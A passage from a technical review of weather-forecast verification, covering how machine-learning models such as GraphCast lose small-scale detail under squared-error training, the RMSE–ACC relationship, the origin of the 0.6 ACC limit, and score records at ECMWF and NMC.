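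Atmospheric spectra fall steeply towards short wavelengths. At large scales, the wind's spectral power falls with about the cube of the wavenumber, so halving the wavelength leaves about an eighth of the power. If that rule held everywhere above wavenumber 5, waves shorter than 800 km would hold only 1% of the variance. A forecast can therefore lose most of its fine detail while its total activity hardly changes. Spectra are usually plotted on logarithmic axes, which make such a loss look much larger than its effect on global RMSE.

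The spectrum of HRES stays almost the same at all lead times. HRES has somewhat more small-scale power than ERA5, probably because its grid is finer. The ensemble mean loses power at short wavelengths first and then at longer ones, and it would eventually become climatology.

For wind, humidity and rain, most of the machine-learning models lose small-scale power between 6 hours and 3 days, and then their spectra stop changing. Rasp and colleagues link this to the models' training windows of one to three days. GraphCast's training minimised the error of forecasts up to three days long, and Pangu-Weather's longest step is one day, so neither was trained to produce the stronger smoothing that would suit day 10. This helps explain why the ensemble mean, which keeps getting smoother, overtakes them. NeuralGCM has less small-scale power from the start because its grid is coarser, but its spectrum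 changes little with lead time.

In Z500, by contrast, most of the machine-learning models gain small-scale power as the forecast proceeds. GraphCast's gain appears as peaks at wavelengths around 100 km, and the model loses power at somewhat longer wavelengths. The paper *GraphCast* suggests that the peaks arise because small spurious features are left behind each time the model converts between the latitude-longitude grid and its internal mesh. Much of the small-scale power in a spectrum can thus be unrelated to the weather, so Rasp and colleagues call a matching spectrum necessary but not sufficient for realism.

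Garg and colleagues looked for the cause of the smoothing by comparing ten models. Seven were trained to minimise squared error, and all seven lost small-scale power, even though their designs had little in common. For Z500, their power typically fell below half of ERA5's at wavelengths under about 500 km on day 5 and about 1,300 km on day 15. (Rasp and colleagues saw little change after day 3, but they plotted fewer models.) The three models with other training objectives, Atlas, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of AIFS, kept their small-scale power. This suggests that the training objective causes the smoothing, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment because the models also differ in data and training procedure.

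### Blurring both forecasts before scoring

If smoothing lowers the RMSE, GraphCast's lead over HRES might come from smoothing alone. GraphCast's developers checked this by scoring both models again after optimal blurring. An optimal filter multiplies each wavelength of the forecast by whatever factor gives the lowest squared error. In the notation used earlier for wavelength bands, that factor is ρₖAₖ/Fₖ, and the error that remains is:

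RMSE² = Σₖ Aₖ²(1 − ρₖ²)

The forecast's own amplitude Fₖ has dropped out, so neither model can gain any further by damping its waves.

GraphCast's developers filtered out wavelengths shorter than a series of cutoffs from both the forecasts and the verifying fields, then computed the RMSE. In most comparisons, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES both before filtering and at every resolution that forecasters normally use for scoring. The exceptions included 2 m temperature at several lead times, and temperature and eastward wind at 500 hPa after 12 hours. In the 500 hPa comparisons, GraphCast did better on the full 0.25-degree grid, but HRES did better at resolutions of around 0.5 to 2.5 degrees, a range that includes the usual scoring grid of 1.5 degrees.

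When the squared error was split by wavelength, GraphCast had smaller errors than HRES at all wavelengths for most variables from day 2 onwards. The improvement therefore did not come only from removing unpredictable detail, which would have reduced errors only at short wavelengths. At lead times of 12 to 24 hours, HRES had smaller errors at wavelengths between about 200 and 2,000 km for several variables, including Z500 and 850 hPa temperature.

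*Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) gives Z500 errors for 2020. At day 5 they are 308 m²/s² for HRES and 276 for GraphCast, and at day 10 they are 805 for HRES and 734 for GraphCast. The RMSE of climatology, which equals the verifying activity A, is 823. If HRES has realistic activity, a rough calculation suggests that the best uniform damping would lower its error to about 303 at day 5 and 702 at day 10. At day 5, that closes only about a sixth of the gap between HRES and GraphCast. At day 10, a damped HRES would beat the unfiltered GraphCast, so a fair comparison at that range has to filter both.

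Optimal blurring does not fully correct for differences in smoothing between forecasts. It treats a given wavelength the same way everywhere and on every date, whereas an ensemble mean smooths strongly only where the members differ. Suppose the members of an ideal ensemble each have an ACC of 0.6 and, for simplicity, every wavelength is equally predictable. Optimal blurring lowers a single member's RMSE from 0.89A to 0.80A, but the ensemble mean has an RMSE of 0.63A. The mean would therefore keep most of its advantage in the test, even though it comes from the same model as the members. A machine-learning model trained on squared error can also learn to smooth selectively. The test rules out simple filtering as the explanation for GraphCast's lead, but it does not establish that GraphCast predicts the movement of individual weather systems better than HRES.

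*GraphCast* also compares versions of the model trained over shorter and longer forecasts. Training over longer forecasts made the forecasts blurrier and lowered their RMSE at long lead times, and the RMSE was still lower after optimal blurring. Stopping the training early would give sharper forecasts but lose some skill.

### Training GraphCast to keep its detail

Subich and colleagues, at Canada's weather service, changed GraphCast's training objective but not its design. They first checked that squared error causes the smoothing by tracking 850 hPa temperature at wavelengths of about 400 km while training a coarser version of GraphCast. The ratio of forecast to true amplitude stayed close to the correlation between forecast and truth throughout training, as the theory predicts. The ratio dropped soon after training began, then partly recovered as the model learned to predict these waves.

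Their new objective starts from the squared error, split into two parts for each wavelength band:

squared error = Σₖ [ (Fₖ − Aₖ)² + 2·Fₖ·Aₖ·(1 − ρₖ) ]

Fₖ and Aₖ here are the amplitudes of the full fields, without subtracting climatology. The first part is the error in amplitude. The second comes from decorrelation, meaning that the waves are in the wrong places. The trouble is that the second part also contains Fₖ, so a model can reduce it by weakening waves that it cannot place. The modified objective removes this incentive:

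modified error = Σₖ [ (Fₖ − Aₖ)² + 2·max(Fₖ², Aₖ²)·(1 − ρₖ) ]

When the forecast waves are weaker than the real ones, the maximum is Aₖ², which the model cannot change. The table shows the effect for one band with a true amplitude of 1 and a correlation of 0.6.

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Modified error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
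| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Squared error is lowest at an amplitude of 0.6, whereas the modified error is lowest at 1.0. The modified objective has no adjustable settings. NeuralGCM also produces fairly sharp forecasts, but it uses a weighted mix of several objectives together with a conventional solver for the flow. Subich and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell which of these prevents the smoothing.

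The new objective was used to fine-tune an already trained version of GraphCast with 13 vertical levels. Fine-tuning began with single six-hour steps and moved to gradually longer forecasts of up to 12 steps, or three days. The training data were operational ECMWF analyses for 2016–2021, and the tests used 2022. Fine-tuning took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of similar size from scratch.

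Subich and colleagues report that fine-tuning GraphCast improved its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km. Effective resolution is the shortest wavelength at which a model still behaves realistically, and it is usually much coarser than the grid. For the original GraphCast, they set it at the wavelength where five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the power, which was 1,250 km. The fine-tuned model never showed this kind of steady loss, so they instead used the wavelength below which its longer forecasts had too much power, which was 160 km. Because the two numbers measure different faults, their ratio of about eight is not a clean measure of the gain, although Garg and colleagues treat it as a factor-of-eight improvement. The spectra clearly show that the new model kept far more detail.

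A version fine-tuned only on single steps had too much power at scales below about 450 km. Its longer forecasts also agreed less well with the analysis at all scales. This matches the finding in *GraphCast* that training over longer forecasts has benefits beyond making the forecasts smoother.

#### RMSE and ensemble spread

Subich and colleagues tested whether the restored detail was more than noise by building small ensembles. Each ensemble combined nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. The RMSE of the ensemble mean changed little, but the spread between the members increased. This was an improvement because the members of such ensembles of machine-learning forecasts normally differ too little relative to their errors.

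They also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole range of ensemble values with the value that occurred. A lower CRPS is better. To separate the effect of the new objective from that of extra training, they gave two other copies of GraphCast the same additional training with conventional objectives.

| Version of GraphCast | Z500, day 5 (m²/s²) | Z500, day 7.5 (m²/s²) | 850 hPa eastward wind, day 5 (m/s) |
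| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.3 | 162.5 | 1.340 |
| Extra training, squared error | 82.1 | 155.7 | 1.335 |
| Extra training, absolute error | 80.6 | 155.4 | 1.313 |
| Extra training, modified objective | 80.5 | 153.3 | 1.341 |

Most of the improvement in Z500 came from the extra training, since 58% of it at day 5 and 74% at day 7.5 also appeared when the model was trained further on squared error. For wind, the modified objective brought no improvement on this score at day 5. The version trained on absolute error did best, although its forecasts were still too smooth. Rain forecasts got worse at short lead times. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is poorly suited to being split into waves because it is local and never negative.

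The RMSE results are only for the means of nine-forecast ensembles, and averaging smooths away much of the restored detail. If the ACC stays the same, restoring a single forecast's full activity should raise its RMSE, by 12% at an ACC of 0.6. The sharper model could easily rank below the original on single-forecast RMSE at long lead times, even if it predicts the weather just as well.

#### Cyclones and strong winds

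The clearest benefits were in local extremes. For tropical cyclones in forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, the original GraphCast predicted winds that were too weak and central pressures that were too high, and the bias grew with lead time. The fine-tuned model stayed about as close to the observed strength as the ECMWF analyses, which are themselves somewhat too weak. The two versions had equivalent errors in storm position. Both predicted the position of Hurricane Ian to within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Smoothing hardly affects the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone, but it weakens the storm's small core.

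Subich and colleagues also compared the distribution of five-day wind forecasts with reports from North American weather stations. The original model's winds were too weak across the whole distribution, especially in summer, while the fine-tuned model's winds matched the analyses. The analyses' winds were still weaker than those observed. The strongest 2% of winds exceeded about 11.5 m/s in the observations and about 10 m/s in the analyses. Both versions of the model had realistic extremes of 2 m temperature. Much of the fine detail in temperature follows the terrain, which the models receive as a fixed input, so minimizing squared error removes little of it.

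### Spectral coherence

Spectral coherence measures how well the waves in the forecast line up with those in the verifying field, so it can distinguish correct detail from invented detail, which a spectrum cannot do. It is the ρₖ in the formulas above and, like the ACC, does not change with damping. If a forecast displaces everything by 50 km, the coherence is 0.997 for a wave 4,000 km long and 0.71 for one 400 km long, whatever their amplitudes.

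Pereira and colleagues used coherence to evaluate PARADIS, a machine-learning model with a component that carries features along learned paths, much as wind carries air. At short wavelengths, PARADIS's Z500 forecasts had more power and higher coherence than those of GraphCast and Aurora. Its advantage over Pangu-Weather was smaller. Averaging over possible outcomes tends to raise coherence, which should have favored the smoother models. PARADIS still scored higher, which is good evidence that its extra detail was partly correct.

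The same measure showed the opposite when Pereira and colleagues retrained a coarser PARADIS without its transport component, which moves features. The forecast's spectrum was badly distorted by day 3, and its coherence collapsed. Versions that lacked one of the other two main components stayed close to the full model. The version without transport was also smaller than the full model, with 40 million parameters instead of 61 million, but another reduced version did much better with only 32 million.

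### Does smoothing lower the ACC?

Garg and colleagues found that their ten models ranked differently by RMSE than by ACC at some lead times. They suggest that heavy smoothing can reduce the RMSE while lowering the ACC, because it blurs the pattern of anomalies. If this were generally true, a high ACC would be a simple check that a low RMSE had not come from smoothing.

Most of the evidence suggests that smoother forecasts tend to have higher ACC. ECMWF's ensemble mean is much smoother than its members, yet its Z500 ACC at day 9 matches theirs at day 7. In Garg and colleagues' own results, FengWu, FuXi and AIFS had the best Z500 scores on both RMSE and ACC at most lead times. Yet FengWu had the worst value of the ten models (0.34, where 1 is perfect) and AIFS the second worst (0.59) on an index of how closely the spectrum of 500 hPa wind matched ERA5 at day 5. This comparison is indirect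 because the index is for wind rather than Z500.

The errors that Pereira and colleagues report allow a more direct test. They found that FuXi and another machine-learning model, Baguan, lost much of their activity after about day 5, while PARADIS stayed close to ERA5. An RMSE below A√(1 − ACC²) is impossible, so each model's RMSE sets a lower limit on its ACC. For a model with nearly full activity, the identity gives the ACC itself. With A = 823 m²/s², the Z500 values for 2020 are:

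| Model | RMSE, day 5 (m²/s²) | RMSE, day 10 (m²/s²) | ACC implied at day 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARADIS | 272 | 748 | about 0.59 |
| FuXi | 280 | 634 | at least 0.64 |
| Baguan | 275 | 628 | at least 0.65 |
| HRES | 308 | 805 | about 0.52 |

These are estimates for the pooled, uncentred ACC, and they assume that PARADIS and HRES are as active as ERA5. If either is slightly less active, its ACC is even lower. The two smooth models therefore led on ACC as well as RMSE at day 10. Damping alone cannot explain their lead, because the best uniform damping would lower PARADIS's RMSE only to about 666 m²/s².

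Smoothing can still lower the ACC if it removes waves that the model could have predicted. A model that learns a single compromise level of smoothing for forecasts of up to three days may smooth too much at 12 hours, which could be one reason why HRES did better than GraphCast at middle wavelengths at that lead time. RMSE and ACC can also rank two models differently when smoothing has not lowered either model's ACC. If one model has an ACC of 0.58 and optimally damped anomalies, and another has an ACC of 0.60 and full-sized anomalies, the first has the lower RMSE (0.81A against 0.89A), but damping did not cause its lower ACC. The claim therefore does not hold in general, and a high ACC is not evidence that a forecast is sharp.

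### Smoothness and physical balance

In a 2024 paper, Bonavita argued that machine-learning models achieve good error scores without reproducing the physical balances of the atmosphere. Bröcker and colleagues cite the paper when they call for verification beyond the RMSE, and again for the observation that overly smooth fields are a problem particularly in transformers, a common type of neural network. The ten-model comparison suggests that the training objective matters more than the type of network, since other types trained on squared error also lost detail.

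Smoothing affects some physical relationships much more than others. Away from the equator, large-scale winds are nearly in geostrophic balance, in which the pressure gradient and the effect of the Earth's rotation cancel. The equation for this balance is linear, so if every member of an ensemble satisfies it, their average does too. Wind speed is not a linear function of the wind components, so averaging the components can lower it. If the wind is equally likely to be 10 m/s from the west or 10 m/s from the south, the averaged components give a wind of only 7 m/s. Rasp and colleagues found a bias of this kind in GraphCast, whose wind speeds became too low with lead time although neither wind component had such a bias. They attributed it to difficulty in representing the correlation between the components. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM did not have this bias.

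Garg and colleagues combined four tests of balance into a score from 0 to 1. ERA5 scores only about 0.55, because fronts, gravity waves and other real features disturb the balance. A very smooth forecast can therefore be more balanced than the real atmosphere. At day 5, FengWu had the highest score of the ten models, 0.67, and the least realistic wind spectrum. A sharp forecast can also be less balanced than the real atmosphere. Atlas, which generates forecasts by random sampling and keeps realistic small-scale power, fell to about 0.40 by day 15. Its individual fields had about the right amount of detail, but the detail in the wind no longer fitted that in the pressure field.

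## Routine scores at forecast centres

Forecast centres score their forecasts every day and keep the results for decades. These records cover far more weather than any experiment. But the models, the observations and the atmosphere all changed over that time, so a rising anomaly correlation curve is not by itself evidence of a better model.

### Early use of the ACC

The US National Meteorological Center (NMC) has correlation scores for its 500 hPa forecasts from 1970 onwards. *Skill of Medium Range Forecasts* (Hughes, 1990) plots them for three, four and five days ahead on a grid of 130 points over North America. NMC also used correlations to compare its models' maps of sea-level pressure with those of its human forecasters.

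*Recent Northern Hemisphere mid-latitude medium-range deterministic forecast skill* (Langland and Maue, 2012) cites a 1972 paper by Miyakoda and colleagues, on extended forecasts of winter weather, for the conventional definition of the ACC. NMC's records for the 1980s give hemispheric scores for 20 to 80 degrees latitude, and Langland and Maue use the same band in the Northern Hemisphere.

### Where the 0.6 limit comes from

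In the 1960s, researchers defined the limit of predictability as the lead time at which two forecasts differ as much as two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere. Bengtsson (1981), in *Numerical prediction of atmospheric blocking*, objected that this limit had little practical meaning, since by then a forecast is much worse than climatology. Bengtsson preferred "useful predictability", the earlier lead time at which the forecast error reaches that of climatology.

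In 1979, Hollingsworth and colleagues applied this second definition to a series of ten-day test forecasts at ECMWF. According to Bengtsson, the resulting limit agreed quite well with an independent subjective evaluation, and the ACC at that lead time was around 0.6. Human judgement therefore supported a limit based on RMSE, not on an ACC of 0.6. Langland and Maue credit the limit to a 1980 paper by Hollingsworth and colleagues.

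When forecast anomalies are as large as the real ones, the forecast's error equals that of climatology at an ACC of 0.5. A break-even value of 0.6 implies forecast anomalies about 20% larger than the real ones. Systematic model errors could explain this, because they add to the forecast anomalies. Bengtsson notes that every model then known had such errors. If so, the 0.6 limit partly reflects the faults of 1970s models. The sample was also small. Bengtsson shows seven of the forecasts, all from February 1976, whose useful predictability ranged from less than five days to more than eight.

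NMC also adopted an anomaly correlation of 0.60 as the lower limit for "synoptically useful" forecasts, meaning those useful for placing large weather systems (Hirano 1991, *Medium Range Forecast Model 500MB Forecast Skill Levels 1982-1990*). In 1990, the score for northern winter forecasts fell to 0.60 after 7.2 days. Hirano thought a seven-day forecast might be somewhat useful but cautioned against reading 0.60 as 60% of perfection, citing Murphy and Epstein's finding that actual skill is lower than the anomaly correlation suggests.

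The limit means little for local temperature. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) compares five-day forecasts for two regions in 2025.

| Region | Activity of the analysis | Activity of the forecast | RMSE | ACC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Midwest | 5.89 K | 5.72 K | 2.74 K | 0.88 |
| Siberia | 7.07 K | 6.55 K | 4.74 K | 0.76 |

The Siberian forecasts have anomaly correlations well above 0.6, yet their typical error is almost 5 K. With realistic activity, a Siberian forecast at the 0.6 limit would have an RMSE of 6.3 K, which few users would call useful. The limit is also doubtful for an ensemble mean, because the 1970s evaluation concerned single forecasts with complete weather systems, and a smooth ensemble-mean map can reach 0.6 with far fewer of them. Researchers have also applied the limit to slow variations in tropical winds,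 where it is only a convention.

### ECMWF's headline score

ECMWF's main score for its single forecast is the lead time at which the ACC of 500 hPa height, averaged over one month or 12 months, falls below 80% (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*). ECMWF calculates this separately for Europe and for the extratropics of each hemisphere, with curves going back to 1981. If the ACC averages 83% at day 6 and 74% at day 7, for example, linear interpolation gives a score of 6.3 days. The ensemble has a similar headline score, the lead time at which its CRPS-based skill for 850 hPa temperature falls below 25%.

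Days are easier to understand than correlations, but a gain in days depends on the threshold. In NMC's northern winter forecasts of 1989, the ACC fell from 0.97 to 0.92 between days 2 and 3, and from 0.78 to 0.69 between days 5 and 6. Raising the whole curve by 0.02 would gain about 0.4 days in the first interval but 0.2 in the second. When ECMWF compares itself with other centres, it uses a threshold of 86%, because some centres' forecasts are too short to reach a lower one. The resulting lead times are not comparable with those for a threshold of 80%.

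### Exchanging scores between centres

Under WMO's rules, forecast centres calculate scores to a common standard and exchange them regularly. Each centre verifies its forecasts against its own analysis and against observations from radiosondes, the instruments that weather balloons carry. Using both helps reveal any advantage a centre gains from verifying against its own analysis.

In the tropics, ECMWF's two-day forecasts of 850 hPa wind do not have the lowest error when each centre uses its own analysis, but they have the smallest overall error against radiosondes. Haiden and colleagues explain that smoother analyses and forecasts help to reduce the RMSE against analyses but are less of an advantage against radiosondes. Outside the tropics, ECMWF leads for 500 hPa height against analyses, while the German weather service (DWD) tends to have slightly lower errors against radiosondes at day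 1 for some variables.

A centre that leads in upper-air scores may not lead near the ground. Haiden ranks DWD generally first and ECMWF in the middle in the exchanged scores for 2 m temperature in winter 2025–26, and attributes DWD's lead to a method that continually adjusts model parameters.

### How many days forecasts have gained

Forecasts are usually said to gain about one day of lead time per decade, a figure that the news site The Decoder attributes to Google. This is consistent with *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, in which Thorpe and colleagues found that the ACC of six-day forecasts in the northern extratropics rose by about 7.5 percentage points per decade between 2001 and early 2013. If the ACC falls by eight or nine points per day of lead time at that range, as it did in NMC's 1989 winter forecasts, this is a gain of a little under one day per decade.

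NMC's forecasts improved faster in the 1980s. Hirano measured the gain between 1982 and 1990 by the lead time at which the ACC falls to 0.6 and the lead time at which the RMSE reaches that of climatology.

| Gain in days, 1982–1990 | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern hemisphere, ACC | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Northern hemisphere, RMSE | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
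| Southern hemisphere, ACC | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Southern hemisphere, RMSE | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The gains are larger by RMSE than by ACC in every season, and a change in activity probably explains part of the difference. The RMSE reached that of climatology when the ACC was about 0.54 in the northern winter of 1984, and about 0.47 in 1989. Since the break-even ACC is half the ratio of forecast to real activity, the forecast anomalies went from about 8% too large to 6% too small. That lowers the RMSE even if the forecast pattern is no better. Hirano's data contain only the 12 longest waves around the globe, so the change was not just a loss of fine detail.

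Forecasts for the southern hemisphere improved more, but from a lower level. A US National Academies history of ECMWF's scores also shows the gap between the hemispheres narrowing.

Progress at short range does not carry over fully to longer ranges. ECMWF's *Some Aspects of the Improvement in Skill of Numerical Weather Prediction* describes work by Simmons and colleagues on forecasts from 1980 to 1994. Errors a few days ahead fell considerably, but small errors grew faster in newer versions of the model, which offset part of the gain at longer ranges.

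### Separating easy years from better models

Scores also improve when the weather is easier to predict, which can be checked simply by comparing the forecast with persistence. NMC's northern forecasts improved sharply between 1988 and 1989. The lead time at which the ACC fell to 0.6 grew by 0.8 days in winter and spring, when the flow was also more persistent than the year before, and by 0.5 days in summer, when the flow's persistence had hardly changed. Hirano concluded that about a third of the winter and spring gain came from the more persistent flow.

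In the 12 months to July 2025, ECMWF's six-day RMSE for 500 hPa height reached its lowest value so far in both hemispheres. Persistence forecasts had also become slightly more accurate in the south, which probably helped, but less accurate in the north, so the northern improvement is more convincing.

Persistence is a crude measure of difficulty, however. Bengtsson studied a forecast from 16 January 1979 of blocked flow over the North Atlantic region. The weather changed so much that persistence was as bad as climatology after one or two days, but the changes were predictable, and the model forecast remained useful for more than 12 days.

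A better control is a fixed, older version of the model, run for the same dates as the operational model. Any change in its scores must come from the weather or the observations. Thorpe and colleagues used the ERA-Interim system, which runs the early 2007 version of the IFS at a grid spacing of 80 km. The ACC of its six-day forecasts rose by only about 1.5 points per decade from 2001, most likely because observations improved. That leaves about 6 of the 7.5 points attributable to better models and data assimilation.

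Thorpe and colleagues made this comparison because the ACC of HRES had stopped rising at the end of 2009 and stayed level for more than three years, despite several upgrades. The fixed system's ACC was unusually high from mid-2009 to mid-2011 and then dropped. The weather was therefore easier to forecast at the start of the period, and improvements to HRES later made up for weather that was harder to forecast. The lead of HRES over the fixed system kept growing, and its RMSE mostly kept falling.

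Subtracting the two ACCs does not remove the weather's influence completely. Suppose the operational model has an RMSE of 53 m and the fixed model 62 m. With an activity of 94 m, their ACCs are 0.84 and 0.78, a gap of 5.9 points before rounding. If the activity rises to 100 m and neither RMSE changes, the gap shrinks to 5.2 points. A ratio avoids this. For models with realistic activity, the identity between the scores gives:

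(1 − ACC of new model) / (1 − ACC of fixed model) = (RMSE of new model / RMSE of fixed model)²

The activity of the atmosphere cancels out, and the ratio is 0.73 in both cases.

ECMWF now uses forecasts with the ERA5 system as its fixed reference. After the IFS upgrade in November 2024, Haiden and colleagues saw no clear rise in the headline ACC score, partly because variations within and between years hid the improvement. But relative to the ERA5 forecasts, 2025 brought the largest gain in skill in over a decade, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The US weather agency NOAA also plots its five-day ACC alongside that of a frozen model, in a record that starts in 1984.

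A fixed model also benefits from new observations, because each forecast starts from an analysis that uses them. The comparison therefore isolates improvements in the forecasting system by excluding most of the benefit from better satellites.

### When the weather raises both scores

Langland and Maue studied five-day forecasts of 500 hPa height from ECMWF, the US Global Forecast System (GFS) and the US Navy between 2006 and 2012. The three systems had different average ACCs, but their scores rose and fell together. The scores were also related to the Arctic Oscillation, a large-scale pressure pattern. In its negative phase, pressure is high over the Arctic and low in the middle latitudes, and blocking is common.

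The negative phase of the oscillation was unusually strong and persistent in the winters of 2009–10 and 2010–11. During those spells, the ACCs of ECMWF and the GFS were typically above 0.90, among the best on record, but their RMSE tended to be higher than during the positive phase.

The two scores disagree because the anomalies grew more than the errors did. If activity rises from 100 to 130 m while the RMSE rises from 50 to 55 m, the ACC increases from 0.88 to 0.91. Langland and Maue conclude that the ACC can be higher during strong anomalies even if the forecasts have not improved. Activity also affects the RMSE, because the same error in position raises it more when the weather systems are stronger. Thorpe and colleagues recommend looking at ACC, RMSE and activity together.

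From 1990, NMC predicted the regional ACC of each day's forecast for one to six days ahead. *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC* (Wobus and Kalnay, 1993) lists three predictors: the agreement between forecasts from different centres, the persistence in the forecast and the size of its anomalies. NMC set their weights by regression on the previous 60 days.

### Forecast busts

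A bust, or dropout, is a forecast with unusually low skill, though there is no single definition. Langland and Maue found that dropouts are more common in summer and autumn, during positive phases of the Arctic Oscillation, and during changes between its phases. Five-day forecasts rarely had an ACC below 0.6.

The same RMSE gives a lower ACC in quiet weather. A list of forecast busts based on ACC will therefore include some quiet summer days with modest errors, while a list based on RMSE will include more stormy winter days.

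Busts often affect several models at once. In Langland and Maue's record, ECMWF or the GFS very rarely scored below 0.80 on a day when the other scored above 0.90. This suggests that the weather was hard to predict or that both centres had the same gaps in observations. In WeatherBench 2, the European bust of March 2020 affected both machine-learning and physics-based forecasts, but the one in August affected only the physics-based forecasts. The August bust may have come from the initial analysis rather than the physics-based model, because HRES and most of the machine-learning models started from different analyses. IFS forecasts started from ERA5 would help to separate the two causes.

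An annual mean does not show how often such failures occur, so ECMWF also counts large errors. For 2 m temperature, it records how often the ensemble's CRPS exceeds 5 K at day 5 in the extratropics. Haiden and colleagues report that this share fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years and is about twice as high in winter as in summer. Haiden also reports that in winter the machine-learning ensemble AIFS ENS usually has 10–20% fewer large errors than the physics-based ensemble, and occasionally 50% fewer. Over Europe, AIFS ENS is not always better, but it has much lower peaks in some of the worst spells.

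### Operational machine-learning forecasts

ECMWF's routine comparison of AIFS with the IFS avoids two problems of retrospective tests. Both models start from the same operational analysis, so neither benefits from later observations. The forecasts are also for weather that occurred after the developers trained AIFS.

AIFS has scored better than the IFS on most measures. ECMWF reports that medium-range errors are 5–15% lower for AIFS than for the IFS for most surface and upper-air variables. The table gives more specific results.

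| Score | Forecasts compared | Verified against | Advantage of AIFS | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z500 ACC, northern extratropics | Single | Analysis | About a third of a day | Haiden and colleagues |
| 850 hPa temperature, RMSE at day 5 | Single | Not specified | 10% lower | Haiden |
| 850 hPa temperature, CRPS | Ensembles | Analysis | Up to 10% lower | Haiden |
| 2 m temperature, CRPS | Ensembles | Weather stations | Up to 15% lower | Haiden |

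A third of a day is about as large as the IFS's lead over other centres. Physics-based forecasts improve by a little under one day per decade, so they would need almost four years to gain that much. The result for 850 hPa temperature looks more impressive, because the IFS has reduced its five-day RMSE by 40% since 1985, and at that average pace another 10% would take about eight years. The two results are for different variables, but smoothing would produce the same kind of difference, since it can lower the RMSE without a matching gain in ACC.

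Other signs also suggest that smoothing plays a part. In the year to July 2025, the Z500 ACC curves of AIFS and GraphCast lay between those of the IFS single forecast and the smoother ensemble mean. In the winter of 2025–26, successive AIFS forecasts of 850 hPa temperature for the same time jumped back and forth about 20% less than those of the IFS, and up to day 5 they were about as steady as the ensemble mean. Steadiness helps forecasters, but it can also come from leaving out uncertain detail. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for version 2 of AIFS Single therefore lists forecast activity next to ACC and RMSE, which lets readers check whether a lower RMSE came with weaker anomalies.

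Haiden and colleagues found that a machine-learning model's lead over physics-based forecasts tends to shrink with time if the model isn't retrained, and that the IFS now scores slightly higher than Pangu-Weather. Like other fixed models, an unchanged machine-learning model gains from better starting analyses but not from improvements to the IFS forecast model.

ECMWF introduced IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS version 2 in May 2026, so the percentages above mostly describe earlier versions. Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, writes that AIFS and Google's WeatherNext 3 are sometimes better than physics-based models on some short-term measures. ECMWF's routine scores support a stronger claim for AIFS, since they show lower errors for most variables throughout the medium range.

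Outside the forecast centres, Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks machine-learning and physics-based models every day, using standard scores and an open toolkit. Daily updates show quickly how a new model performs, but a short period cannot settle a close ranking. Geer estimates that a month of forecasts is too short to detect a 1% difference, even between similar systems. The US weather service also runs a machine-learning model. A fair comparison with the GFS requires starting both models from the same analysis and verifying them against the same field, as at ECMWF.

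ECMWF's experimental model that forecasts directly from observations has no analysis of its own, so the WMO practice of scoring each system against its own analysis cannot apply to it. Scoring it against the IFS analysis would favour the IFS at short lead times, so observations are the fairer reference. ECMWF runs two versions of the model daily, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km, and archives the forecasts together with the observations for verification.

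## Benchmark comparisons of machine-learning and physics-based models

A benchmark fixes the dates, grid and scores in advance, so that anyone can test a new model on the same past weather. The original WeatherBench appeared in 2020, when machine-learning models were still far less accurate than physics-based ones. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) rescored its three-day forecasts of 850 hPa temperature for 2017 and 2018. The machine-learning forecasts came from a neural network and a linear regression, and the physics-based forecasts came from HRES and two runs on coarser grids. The physics-based forecasts were clearly better on RMSE, ACC and three other measures.

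Other groups then used the WeatherBench data to try larger networks, one of which used grid cells more than 600 km wide at the equator. Rasp and colleagues write that none of these models came close to the skill of physics-based forecasts.

### From Keisler to GraphCast

Progress sped up in early 2022 with Keisler's graph neural network, which had a grid spacing of 1 degree and took five and a half days to train on a single graphics processor. Its upper-air scores were comparable to those of some operational physics-based models, though not the best ones. FourCastNet, also from 2022, reduced the grid spacing to 0.25 degrees. Pangu-Weather and then GraphCast, both published in 2023, outperformed HRES on many deterministic scores.

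Pereira and colleagues give global Z500 scores for 2020 that include these two models and some of their successors. They scored every model, including HRES, against ERA5.

| Model | RMSE, day 1 (m²/s²) | RMSE, day 3 | RMSE, day 5 | RMSE, day 10 | ACC, day 5 | ACC, day 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 48.6 | 139 | 308 | 805 | 0.929 | 0.514 |
| Pangu-Weather | 46.0 | 136 | 296 | 781 | 0.934 | 0.539 |
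| GraphCast | 41.2 | 126 | 276 | 734 | 0.942 | 0.573 |
| FuXi | 42.8 | 128 | 280 | 634 | 0.941 | 0.645 |
| Baguan | 43.0 | 129 | 275 | 628 | 0.942 | 0.654 |
| PARADIS | 38.6 | 119 | 272 | 748 | 0.944 | 0.574 |

Pangu-Weather leads HRES in RMSE by 5% on day 1 and by 2–4% after that. GraphCast leads HRES by 15% on day 1 and by about 9–10% later. ACC differs little between the models at short range because the errors are still small compared with the anomalies. On day 3, all six models score between 0.986 and 0.990.

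FuXi matches GraphCast's RMSE on day 5 and has a 14% lower RMSE on day 10. It uses separate networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15, so each network can learn the amount of smoothing that suits its forecast range.

### Reading a WeatherBench 2 scorecard

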